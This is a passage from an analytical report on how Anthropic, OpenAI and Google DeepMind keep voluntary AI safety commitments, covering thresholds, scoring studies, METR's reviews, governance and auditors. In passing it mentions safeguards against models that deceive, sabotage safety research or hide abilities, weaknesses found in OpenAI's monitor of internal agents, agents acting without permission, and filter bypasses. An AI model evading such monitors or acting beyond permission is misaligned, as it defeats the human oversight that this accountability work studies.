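The last two statements are consistent because the threshold can be met in two ways. A model meets it by being able to replace Anthropic's research staff, and the company thought Mythos 5.2 was not close to that. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. The November finding was based on this second condition.

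Counting expected progress makes sense because a company that waited for proof would act late. By the time a new model's test results show that progress has sped up, researchers have already done the work behind the model, and the faster research continues while they measure it. But readers can examine a published test result much more easily than a private forecast, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when it expected it.

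#### What the old policy would have required

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for a model able to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". That definition differs from the current one, so the November finding might not have met it. If it had, Anthropic would have faced much heavier demands than it does under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

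| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of weights | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states, and possibly more | Ambitious research projects on security; protection against states is a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Argument that the models are safe | An expected "affirmative case" explaining how Anthropic had made the risk acceptable | Alignment assessments and Risk Reports with outside review; a strong safety argument is a recommendation |
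| Oversight inside the company | Monitoring and other measures, as the safety argument required | Records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats from staff and models |
| Testing of filters | No requirement specific to this threshold | Internal testers who find more weaknesses than the participants in Anthropic's bug bounties |
| If the safeguards are not ready | Stop, unless the exception for careless competitors applies | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |

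The new measures are useful, and some are more specific than the old ones. Comprehensive records might have caught the filter failure on the contractor platforms much sooner. But Anthropic could complete every item in its company plan and still be unable to stop a state from stealing its model weights. Under version 2.2, the company also had to define the necessary safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold. A finding about future models would have made defining those safeguards urgent.

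Anthropic might not have paused under the old policy either, because it could have used the policy's exception if a competitor had reached the same threshold without similar protection. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government for regulation. Under version 3.4, Anthropic needs no exception because it has not promised state-level security at this threshold.

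The promises that depend on competitors could require a delay if Anthropic had a clear lead, but such a lead is hard to establish when, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are so close. The finding on 10 November therefore did not by itself oblige Anthropic to hold back a model.

#### The critics and Anthropic's response

Some outsiders thought Anthropic had reached the threshold earlier. On 9 November, the day before Anthropic filed its finding, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Cotra had read her colleagues' investigation of Anthropic and thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had "already been crossed". However, most of the relevant researchers at METR leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by mid-July.

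Mowshowitz also objected that Anthropic had removed important evidence from the published investigation, including its analysis of what might slow further acceleration. He wanted Congress to obtain the full report. Zinner quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That danger is real, since details of how Anthropic automates its research could help others do the same. It also makes the evidence harder to publish as the danger grows.

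Anthropic said in the filing that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that further reports would follow. This is a weak response under an if-then commitment, which is meant to settle the implications beforehand. But the policy did contain a plan, and Anthropic had already reported progress on one part of it, the automated search for weaknesses in its filters.

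Mowshowitz (2026) read the original prospectus in October and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He expected it to slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic partly disproved this on 30 November, when it unilaterally delayed pretraining. Its main reasons for the delay, security and alignment, are also the main concerns at the automated-research threshold, so the threshold finding may have influenced the decision.

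### How much the thresholds changed

The thresholds had their clearest effect on safeguards. Without its rule on doubtful cases, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with weaker safeguards and kept them until someone proved the model was dangerous. OpenAI monitored Astra more widely because of its possible Critical rating, and disclosed the concern before release instead of waiting for the system card.

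The thresholds had much less effect on whether a company released a model. Under the halt written into its framework, OpenAI waited 27 days after announcing that Astra might be Critical before it began releasing the model. Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos-class models for longer, about four months, because of their cyber abilities. Its policy had no cyberattack threshold, so this delay was an executive's decision made outside the framework.

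The companies also found it easier to keep a promise when they had prepared the response in advance. Anthropic had written the ASL-3 standard before Opus 4 needed it. OpenAI had not specified safeguards for a Critical model and had to develop them while Astra was on hold. Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4. It dropped the requirement about nine months before announcing that it had met the automated-research threshold, so there is no way to know whether it would have stopped training to meet the old standard.

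## How well the companies have kept their promises

Few models reach a danger threshold, so most of the companies' promises concern routine work such as testing, publishing reports and protecting weights. These promises fall due every few months, which leaves a longer record to judge. There are four possible findings:

- kept: the company did what it promised, on time
- kept late: it did so after the promised date, or after the release the promise concerned
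- broken: good evidence shows that it didn't do it
- too vague to judge: the wording allows more than one reading, and the answer depends on which is right

A lack of public evidence that a company kept a promise doesn't prove that the company broke it. Changing a promise before it applies isn't a breach either, though it may be just as worrying. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, which no model had yet triggered, as far as outsiders know.

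### What the scoring studies measured

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments of 2023. They took 30 yes-or-no indicators from the text, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

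The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0% and Google 76.7%, or 25, 24 and 23 points out of 30. Only one point separates each company from the next, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of scores, so the order of the three means little. Their lead over the average company is more reliable.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company might protect its weights well and sensibly say little about how. The scores can also be too generous. Most companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, including some that make no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that contradicted it.

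A zero is stronger evidence of noncompliance for public reporting than for the other commitments, because only public reporting required companies to publish something. Two of OpenAI's five missing points were for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. If Wang and colleagues searched thoroughly, those two omissions are close to broken promises. The other commitments are often too vague to judge whether the companies kept them. For example, the companies promised to protect children without saying from what or how.

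The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, published a tracker of the Seoul commitments in February 2025, just after the deadline for publishing a framework. The group found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of their promise. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. The tracker mainly grades policies as written, so a good grade doesn't show that a company follows its policy.

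All three companies published a framework, the simplest of their Seoul promises. Their hardest promise, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds, is too vague to judge because each company sets and applies its own thresholds.

The broadest assessment is the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas and evidence collected up to 3 June. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all answered the institute's survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area, and the institute averaged the grades.

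| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google or Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House indicators met by the end of 2024 | 25 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Index, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Index, July 2026 (A = 4.0) | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.01) |
| Information sharing | B- | B+ | B- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B- | C |
| Governance and accountability | C | B | C- |
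| Current harms | C | B- | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |

All three did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Only OpenAI's overall grade changed between the two editions. It fell, but the drop may have been tiny, because OpenAI scored just 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

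Only one of the index's 37 indicators covers the Seoul commitments, so its grades don't measure how well companies keep their promises. Other indicators deal with user privacy, military contracts, whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade for promising too little.

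The reviewers' one conclusion about promises was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative. This criticism is about what the companies still promise, so an index that looked only for broken promises would have missed it.

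### Two releases without a report in 2025

Google was late in keeping its White House commitment when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. It opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until about three weeks later, and critics complained that the card gave little detail about safety tests. Google explained the delay by saying that the March release was experimental. But the commitment applied to significant public releases and made no exception for experimental ones, which can be just as dangerous.

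The following month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. OpenAI said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. OpenAI has the better case, because the July 2023 commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and OpenAI already offered stronger reasoning models, such as o1. But the promise is too vague to settle the matter, because nobody has defined "overall more powerful" and GPT-4.1 was better than its predecessor at some tasks, including coding.

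Google's reporting has since become fuller. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind published a model card and a longer safety report with its full test results and its plans for reducing the risks. It is harder to tell whether the company keeps its promise that "the appropriate governance function" will approve the remaining risk before a release. The Future of Life Institute says it is still unclear which body inside the company could stop a deployment independently of its executives.

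### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The most serious allegation about a particular release concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model rated High. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's list of measures against misuse, which included automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities. The dispute is about other safeguards, meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that the framework required these too and that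 OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its view, a High cyber rating calls for the extra safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

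Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped rankings for completing tasks on its own. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

That last argument is the strongest. OpenAI published its interpretation in the system card for the model that needed it, so nobody outside the company could have known the rule beforehand. OpenAI also treated two similar doubts differently. It assumed the model was High in cybersecurity when it couldn't tell, but assumed the model fell short on autonomy when it couldn't measure that properly.

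Whether OpenAI kept the promise depends on whether its reading or its critics' reading is right, so the finding must be "too vague to judge". However, OpenAI wrote the vague wording and was still using the April 2025 text in September.

A similar argument followed in July 2026, the month OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin as saying that an internal model appeared to have met OpenAI's definition of Critical in cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, thought so too on "a plain reading". If they were right, the halt in OpenAI's framework should already have applied. But the definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and one serious attack doesn't settle whether the model met that condition.

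### Anthropic's record

Anthropic has published more evidence about its own failures than the others have, starting with a review of the first year of its policy. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the policy's full requirements:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline (kept late).
- It left some basic techniques out of its tests, such as taking the best of several attempts, and so may have underestimated its models (broken).
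- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for (broken).
- It replaced the policy's provisional tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which may or may not have required an update (too vague to judge).

Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. It responded to three of the four partly by changing or clarifying the policy.

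Anthropic has a good record of publishing the reports it promised. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. It has also kept its promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, although the February and August reports were at the long end of that range.

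Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is unusual because most of its goals have dates. The table draws on the company's change log and its *Previous goals* archive, which keeps the original wording.

| Goal | Original date | What happened | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how keeping customer data could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March | Kept |
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Announced on 2 April that two had begun | Kept, at most a day late |
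| Work out what an extremely secure research environment would need and cost | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; prototype built, with little work on physical security | Kept late, and only in part |
| Build a prototype that traces a model's outputs to specific weights | 30 September 2026 | Built and running on live systems | Kept |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour more systematically against its constitution, the published principles it should follow | 1 October 2026 | Goal retired on 19 October, partly unmet | Broken in part |
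| Find ways around biological weapons filters at least as well as all bug bounty participants together | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Kept early, by Anthropic's own test |

These are public goals, not hard commitments, so missing one doesn't violate the policy. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic says falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

Anthropic tested its automated red-teaming system on eight questions from its bug bounties against three generations of filters, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied it in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

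The comparison is slightly easier to pass than the original goal of matching the "collective abilities" of all the participants. Hundreds of people may find many different weaknesses, so a system can beat the best submission on each question and still miss weaknesses that other participants found. Anthropic concluded that its system's findings were more substantial overall, but it designed, ran and graded the test itself. It plans to publish more detail, which would let outsiders check that conclusion.

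Anthropic did less well on its constitution goal. It kept the document up to date and public, and it reports how well its models follow it, but it tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a reasonable ground for stopping, but Anthropic announced the change more than two weeks after the goal was due.

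Anthropic most clearly broke its promises when its biological weapons filters failed for 11 months on its contractor platforms. Its ASL-3 standard allowed exemptions for trusted users, but outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the people with access. The Next Web quotes Anthropic admitting that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers the filters are meant to stop. The failure was accidental and apparently did no harm.

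In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological weapons filters. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

### Why publication is easier to check than testing

Anyone can check whether a Risk Report appeared on time, but a reviewer who wants to check whether its conclusions are sound needs the test results, the methods and sometimes access to the model. METR (2026) had some of these when it reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about automated research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but METR thought the evidence was inadequate to show this.

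Anthropic based part of its case on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the published evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic kept its promise to publish, but a yes-or-no score would not show that what it published was weak.

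The institute's experts faced the same problem with the filters. They finished collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and Anthropic disclosed the failure on 14 August. Between those dates, the index gave Anthropic the highest grades of any company for both current harms and safety frameworks. The institute says it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true.

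Researchers in the White House study could score only what they could see, which affects every overall score. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points and the security of model weights for three, so a company that published a thorough report on a badly protected model could score higher than one that protected its model well and said little. The researchers could hardly have avoided this, but it makes a score of 83.3% a better measure of openness than of safety.

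Ranking the companies by known failures instead would put the most candid one last and give the others a reason to keep quiet. Much of the evidence of Anthropic's failures comes from Anthropic itself, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The others may have had fewer failures, or they may not have looked as hard or disclosed as much.

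## How a voluntary commitment is checked and enforced

If a company breaks a voluntary commitment and doesn't admit it, directors, employees, outside reviewers, governments, customers or shareholders may still find out, and a few of them could penalize it. How well they can hold the company to its commitment depends on what information they can see and whether the company is free to ignore them.

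### Inside the companies

| Company | Who | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Draft Risk Reports and colleagues' criticism of them | Approve or reject a Risk Report, together with the chief executive |
| Anthropic | Board of directors | Risk Reports and what management tells it | Approve changes to the policy and some Risk Reports; dismiss the chief executive |
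| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Risk Reports and regular safety briefings | Elect four of the seven directors; demand an outside review; approve or reject Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Recommend, but not decide |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Management's safety decisions | Delay or halt a release |
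| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | Safety cases and assessments of the remaining risk | Withhold the approval a model needs before external release |

None of these bodies is publicly known to have stopped a release that management wanted. That may mean managers listened to objections early, or that nobody objected strongly enough.

#### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

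Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is Sam McCandlish, one of its seven co-founders, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). He and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally decide together whether a Risk Report is good enough. McCandlish knows the company well and has the standing to argue with Amodei, but isn't independent of him.

A company belonging to Anthropic's seven founders also holds 50.1% of shareholder votes on general matters, according to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for Anthropic's share listing. Those votes don't elect the trust's directors, who are meant to form a majority of the board.

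The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors, in consultation with the company, as Anthropic described when it announced a new trustee. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) names four of them:

- Neil Shah, a global health expert, who chairs the trust
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist
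- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. They can hire experts or ask for an outside review, but he notes that they had not requested a review for the August Risk Report.

The trust can also lose its board majority when a seat is vacant. In October 2026 one of its four seats was empty, so its directors held only three of the six filled seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) adds that the chief executive could break a tie under the rules then in force.

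The listing brought another limit. For one designated seat of the trust's four, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice and put the matter to an employee vote. It can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. The trust needs all four seats for a majority on the seven-member board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees may care deeply about safety, but many also own shares that could lose value if Anthropic slows down.

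Shareholders may also be able to override the trust. In 2023, a large enough majority could amend its terms without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The required majority was to grow over time. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check the current rule. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions but calls it opaque.

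#### OpenAI's board

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no power to block anything. In the case of Astra, it made a recommendation and the company's leaders made the decision. The board's safety committee has more formal power. In September 2024 OpenAI gave it authority to delay a release. A year later, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the model met OpenAI's own thresholds. This agreement is firmer than an ordinary internal rule because state officials can ask whether OpenAI is keeping to it.

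OpenAI also provides the best-known example of a board using its power. On 17 November 2023, its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

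The dispute was about trust in Altman, not a breach of a safety framework, which OpenAI had not yet published. But it shows that a board's legal power may have little effect if staff can threaten to leave and investors can threaten to withhold money. A board that wanted to stop a release would probably need to convince many employees that it was right, which is easier if the evidence is clear and the rule is specific.

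#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's arrangements are the hardest to judge, because its current framework doesn't name the body that must approve the remaining risk. Members of that body can presumably see whatever they ask for, but outsiders can't tell whether those members report to the executives who want the release, or whether they have ever refused to approve a release.

#### Staff who raise concerns

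Employees can often see a broken promise before anyone else. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised them protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, which helps because they can compare it with what they know and with the public version.

A reporting channel can't force the company to act, so staff whose concerns are not addressed have to decide whether to speak publicly. Until May 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it. Some states now protect AI whistleblowers by law.

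Several researchers have recently resigned and spoken out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, who fears that AI could kill everyone. Both were warning about the whole industry, not reporting that a company had broken a particular promise. Their warnings may change public opinion, but they give a regulator or a board little to investigate.

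### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can compare a specific claim with the evidence behind it, which a public warning can't do. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's work on automated research at Anthropic, published in two documents on 5 November 2026. One reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which described the situation as of 15 July. The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving by the autumn.

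#### The dispute over a factor of two

METR agreed with the Risk Report that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

The threshold depends on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration below that level, but Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

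Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. It thought the public version understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public report could easily have imagined 1.3. Still, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic, like those at METR, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

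#### What METR did

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to produce the autumn estimate. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI.

Anthropic showed METR scores for models it had not released, and the dates on which models became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a company can use a stronger model privately for months while outsiders see only the previous generation, so public releases alone can hide faster progress. METR did not test the unreleased models itself and did not ask to.

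| Question | METR's estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About twice as fast | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR |
| How fast are their scores rising on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks? | 1.9 times as fast | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval); 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions |
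| What is the figure if the analysis includes all developers' models? | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks |
| How much of the acceleration comes from AI? | About 80% | A subjective estimate, with substantial uncertainty |

The 80% figure matters because Anthropic's threshold requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, not all of it. METR's central estimates would therefore meet or nearly meet the threshold, but the low end of its range would not.

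METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, but it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff saw early signs of this.

In informal polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish, so a company can become much more productive at individual tasks without improving its models 12 times faster.

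#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models.

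According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR's earlier work involved a milder trade-off between access and publication. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report and found the redactions to the public version justified on balance. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the August report and describes a fairly light review for METR, with no redactions.

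| METR review | Evidence it used | Anthropic's power over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and 10 business days of testing | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Only the internal version of the Risk Report | Could veto or redact it; made no redactions |
| Automated research, 5 November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the most informative evidence |

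The public saw less of METR's evidence when METR had more access, so deeper access doesn't automatically make a safety claim easier for outsiders to check. One remedy would be to let a second reviewer or a government body examine the unredacted evidence and report whether METR's conclusions follow from it.

#### What METR could change

METR can embarrass Anthropic and persuade its staff, but it can't make the company raise a risk rating, add a safeguard or delay a model. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the automated-research threshold. METR's work may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic based its finding on models it expected to build, while METR's published estimates covered progress that had already happened.

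METR had a clearer effect earlier in the year. It criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February Risk Report, expected the company to revise the public text, and wrote a second review that covered the planned changes. It also recommended larger staff surveys with more detailed answers. A reviewer with no formal power can therefore improve a report, especially if the company asked for the review because it wanted criticism.

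Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Partway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have been a useful test of the company's priorities, but Anthropic could cancel it because METR was there by invitation.

### How reviewers get access and who pays them

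Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to employees'. The evaluators are supposed to check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started to receive this access, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also evaluators. Anthropic was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to be independent, meaning they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

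METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, but it receives free tokens to run the models. It also lists access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. This is a much weaker financial tie than an auditor's fee, but METR still needs access to do its work, and it has said that criticising redactions could affect the access companies grant it in future. It also disclosed that one member of its autumn team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

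Accenture has a different interest. It sells services based on Claude to its clients, so a public finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt its business, though the firm is too large to depend on Anthropic. Non-profits such as METR don't have enough staff to review every major model at every company, and using a large consulting firm does solve that problem.

Gyges (2026) asks, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and concludes that it is not. METR has too few people, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it.

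Gyges wrote this before the November reviews, which weaken part of the argument. METR publicly disagreed with how Anthropic had described its most sensitive safety finding and made clear how much evidence was missing, so people with social ties to a company can evidently still criticise it. The objection about authority is much stronger, because a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave or cancel an inspection when the subject becomes inconvenient.

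It is also unclear what evaluators should check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the debate has moved on to auditing before anyone has worked out how to state the claims to be audited. An accountant can check a company's reported profit against agreed rules for calculating it, but AI companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control, and there is no settled method for testing whether a model might try to escape human oversight. An evaluator may then have to report a personal judgement, which leaves readers to decide whom to trust.

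This problem is smaller for practical safeguards such as monitoring. A tester either gets past a monitor or doesn't, so the result is much easier to interpret than an estimate of catastrophic risk. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitored its internal AI agents, and found weaknesses in the version in use up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

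METR has also tried comparing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger of AI agents operating without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. A shared exercise makes it easier to notice when one company provides less than the others, but any company can decline to take part next time.

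### The White House Accord and the planned standards body

Outside review became part of a government agreement on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The accord contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on in early December.

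| Subject | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal oversight | Form a team to monitor model safety | – |
| Outside review | Hire an external auditor | – |
| Technical safety controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Board oversight | – | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies must hire auditors a month before they have to put minimum standards in place, so at first an auditor may have little to audit against. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. And the companies have promised only to "aim" to hold the board meeting, the step most likely to put a bad result in front of someone who could act on it.

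The pledges remain voluntary, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. The government can still ask the companies difficult questions, and it has some reason to care whether they comply, since the White House published the deadlines and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. But a company could hire an undemanding auditor by 31 December and truthfully report that it had complied. Anthropic already had three outside evaluators when it agreed to the deadlines, so the promise to hire an auditor may require little new from it.

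The planned standards body could fill some of these gaps. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful models before their public release. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The body would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need top technical staff and a lot of computing power.

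A shared tester would be harder for one company to dismiss than an evaluator it had invited, and could apply the same tests to every company. The comparison with brokers is incomplete, however, because federal law requires most brokers to join their regulator, which can fine or expel them and is itself supervised by a government agency. An AI standards body created by three companies would have no such power unless the law gave it some.

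Smaller companies might have good reason to fear expensive tests, which could easily favour the biggest companies even if everyone involved acted in good faith. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting the biggest companies write them. As of mid-September there was no consensus on how to proceed.

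### When a broken promise becomes a legal claim

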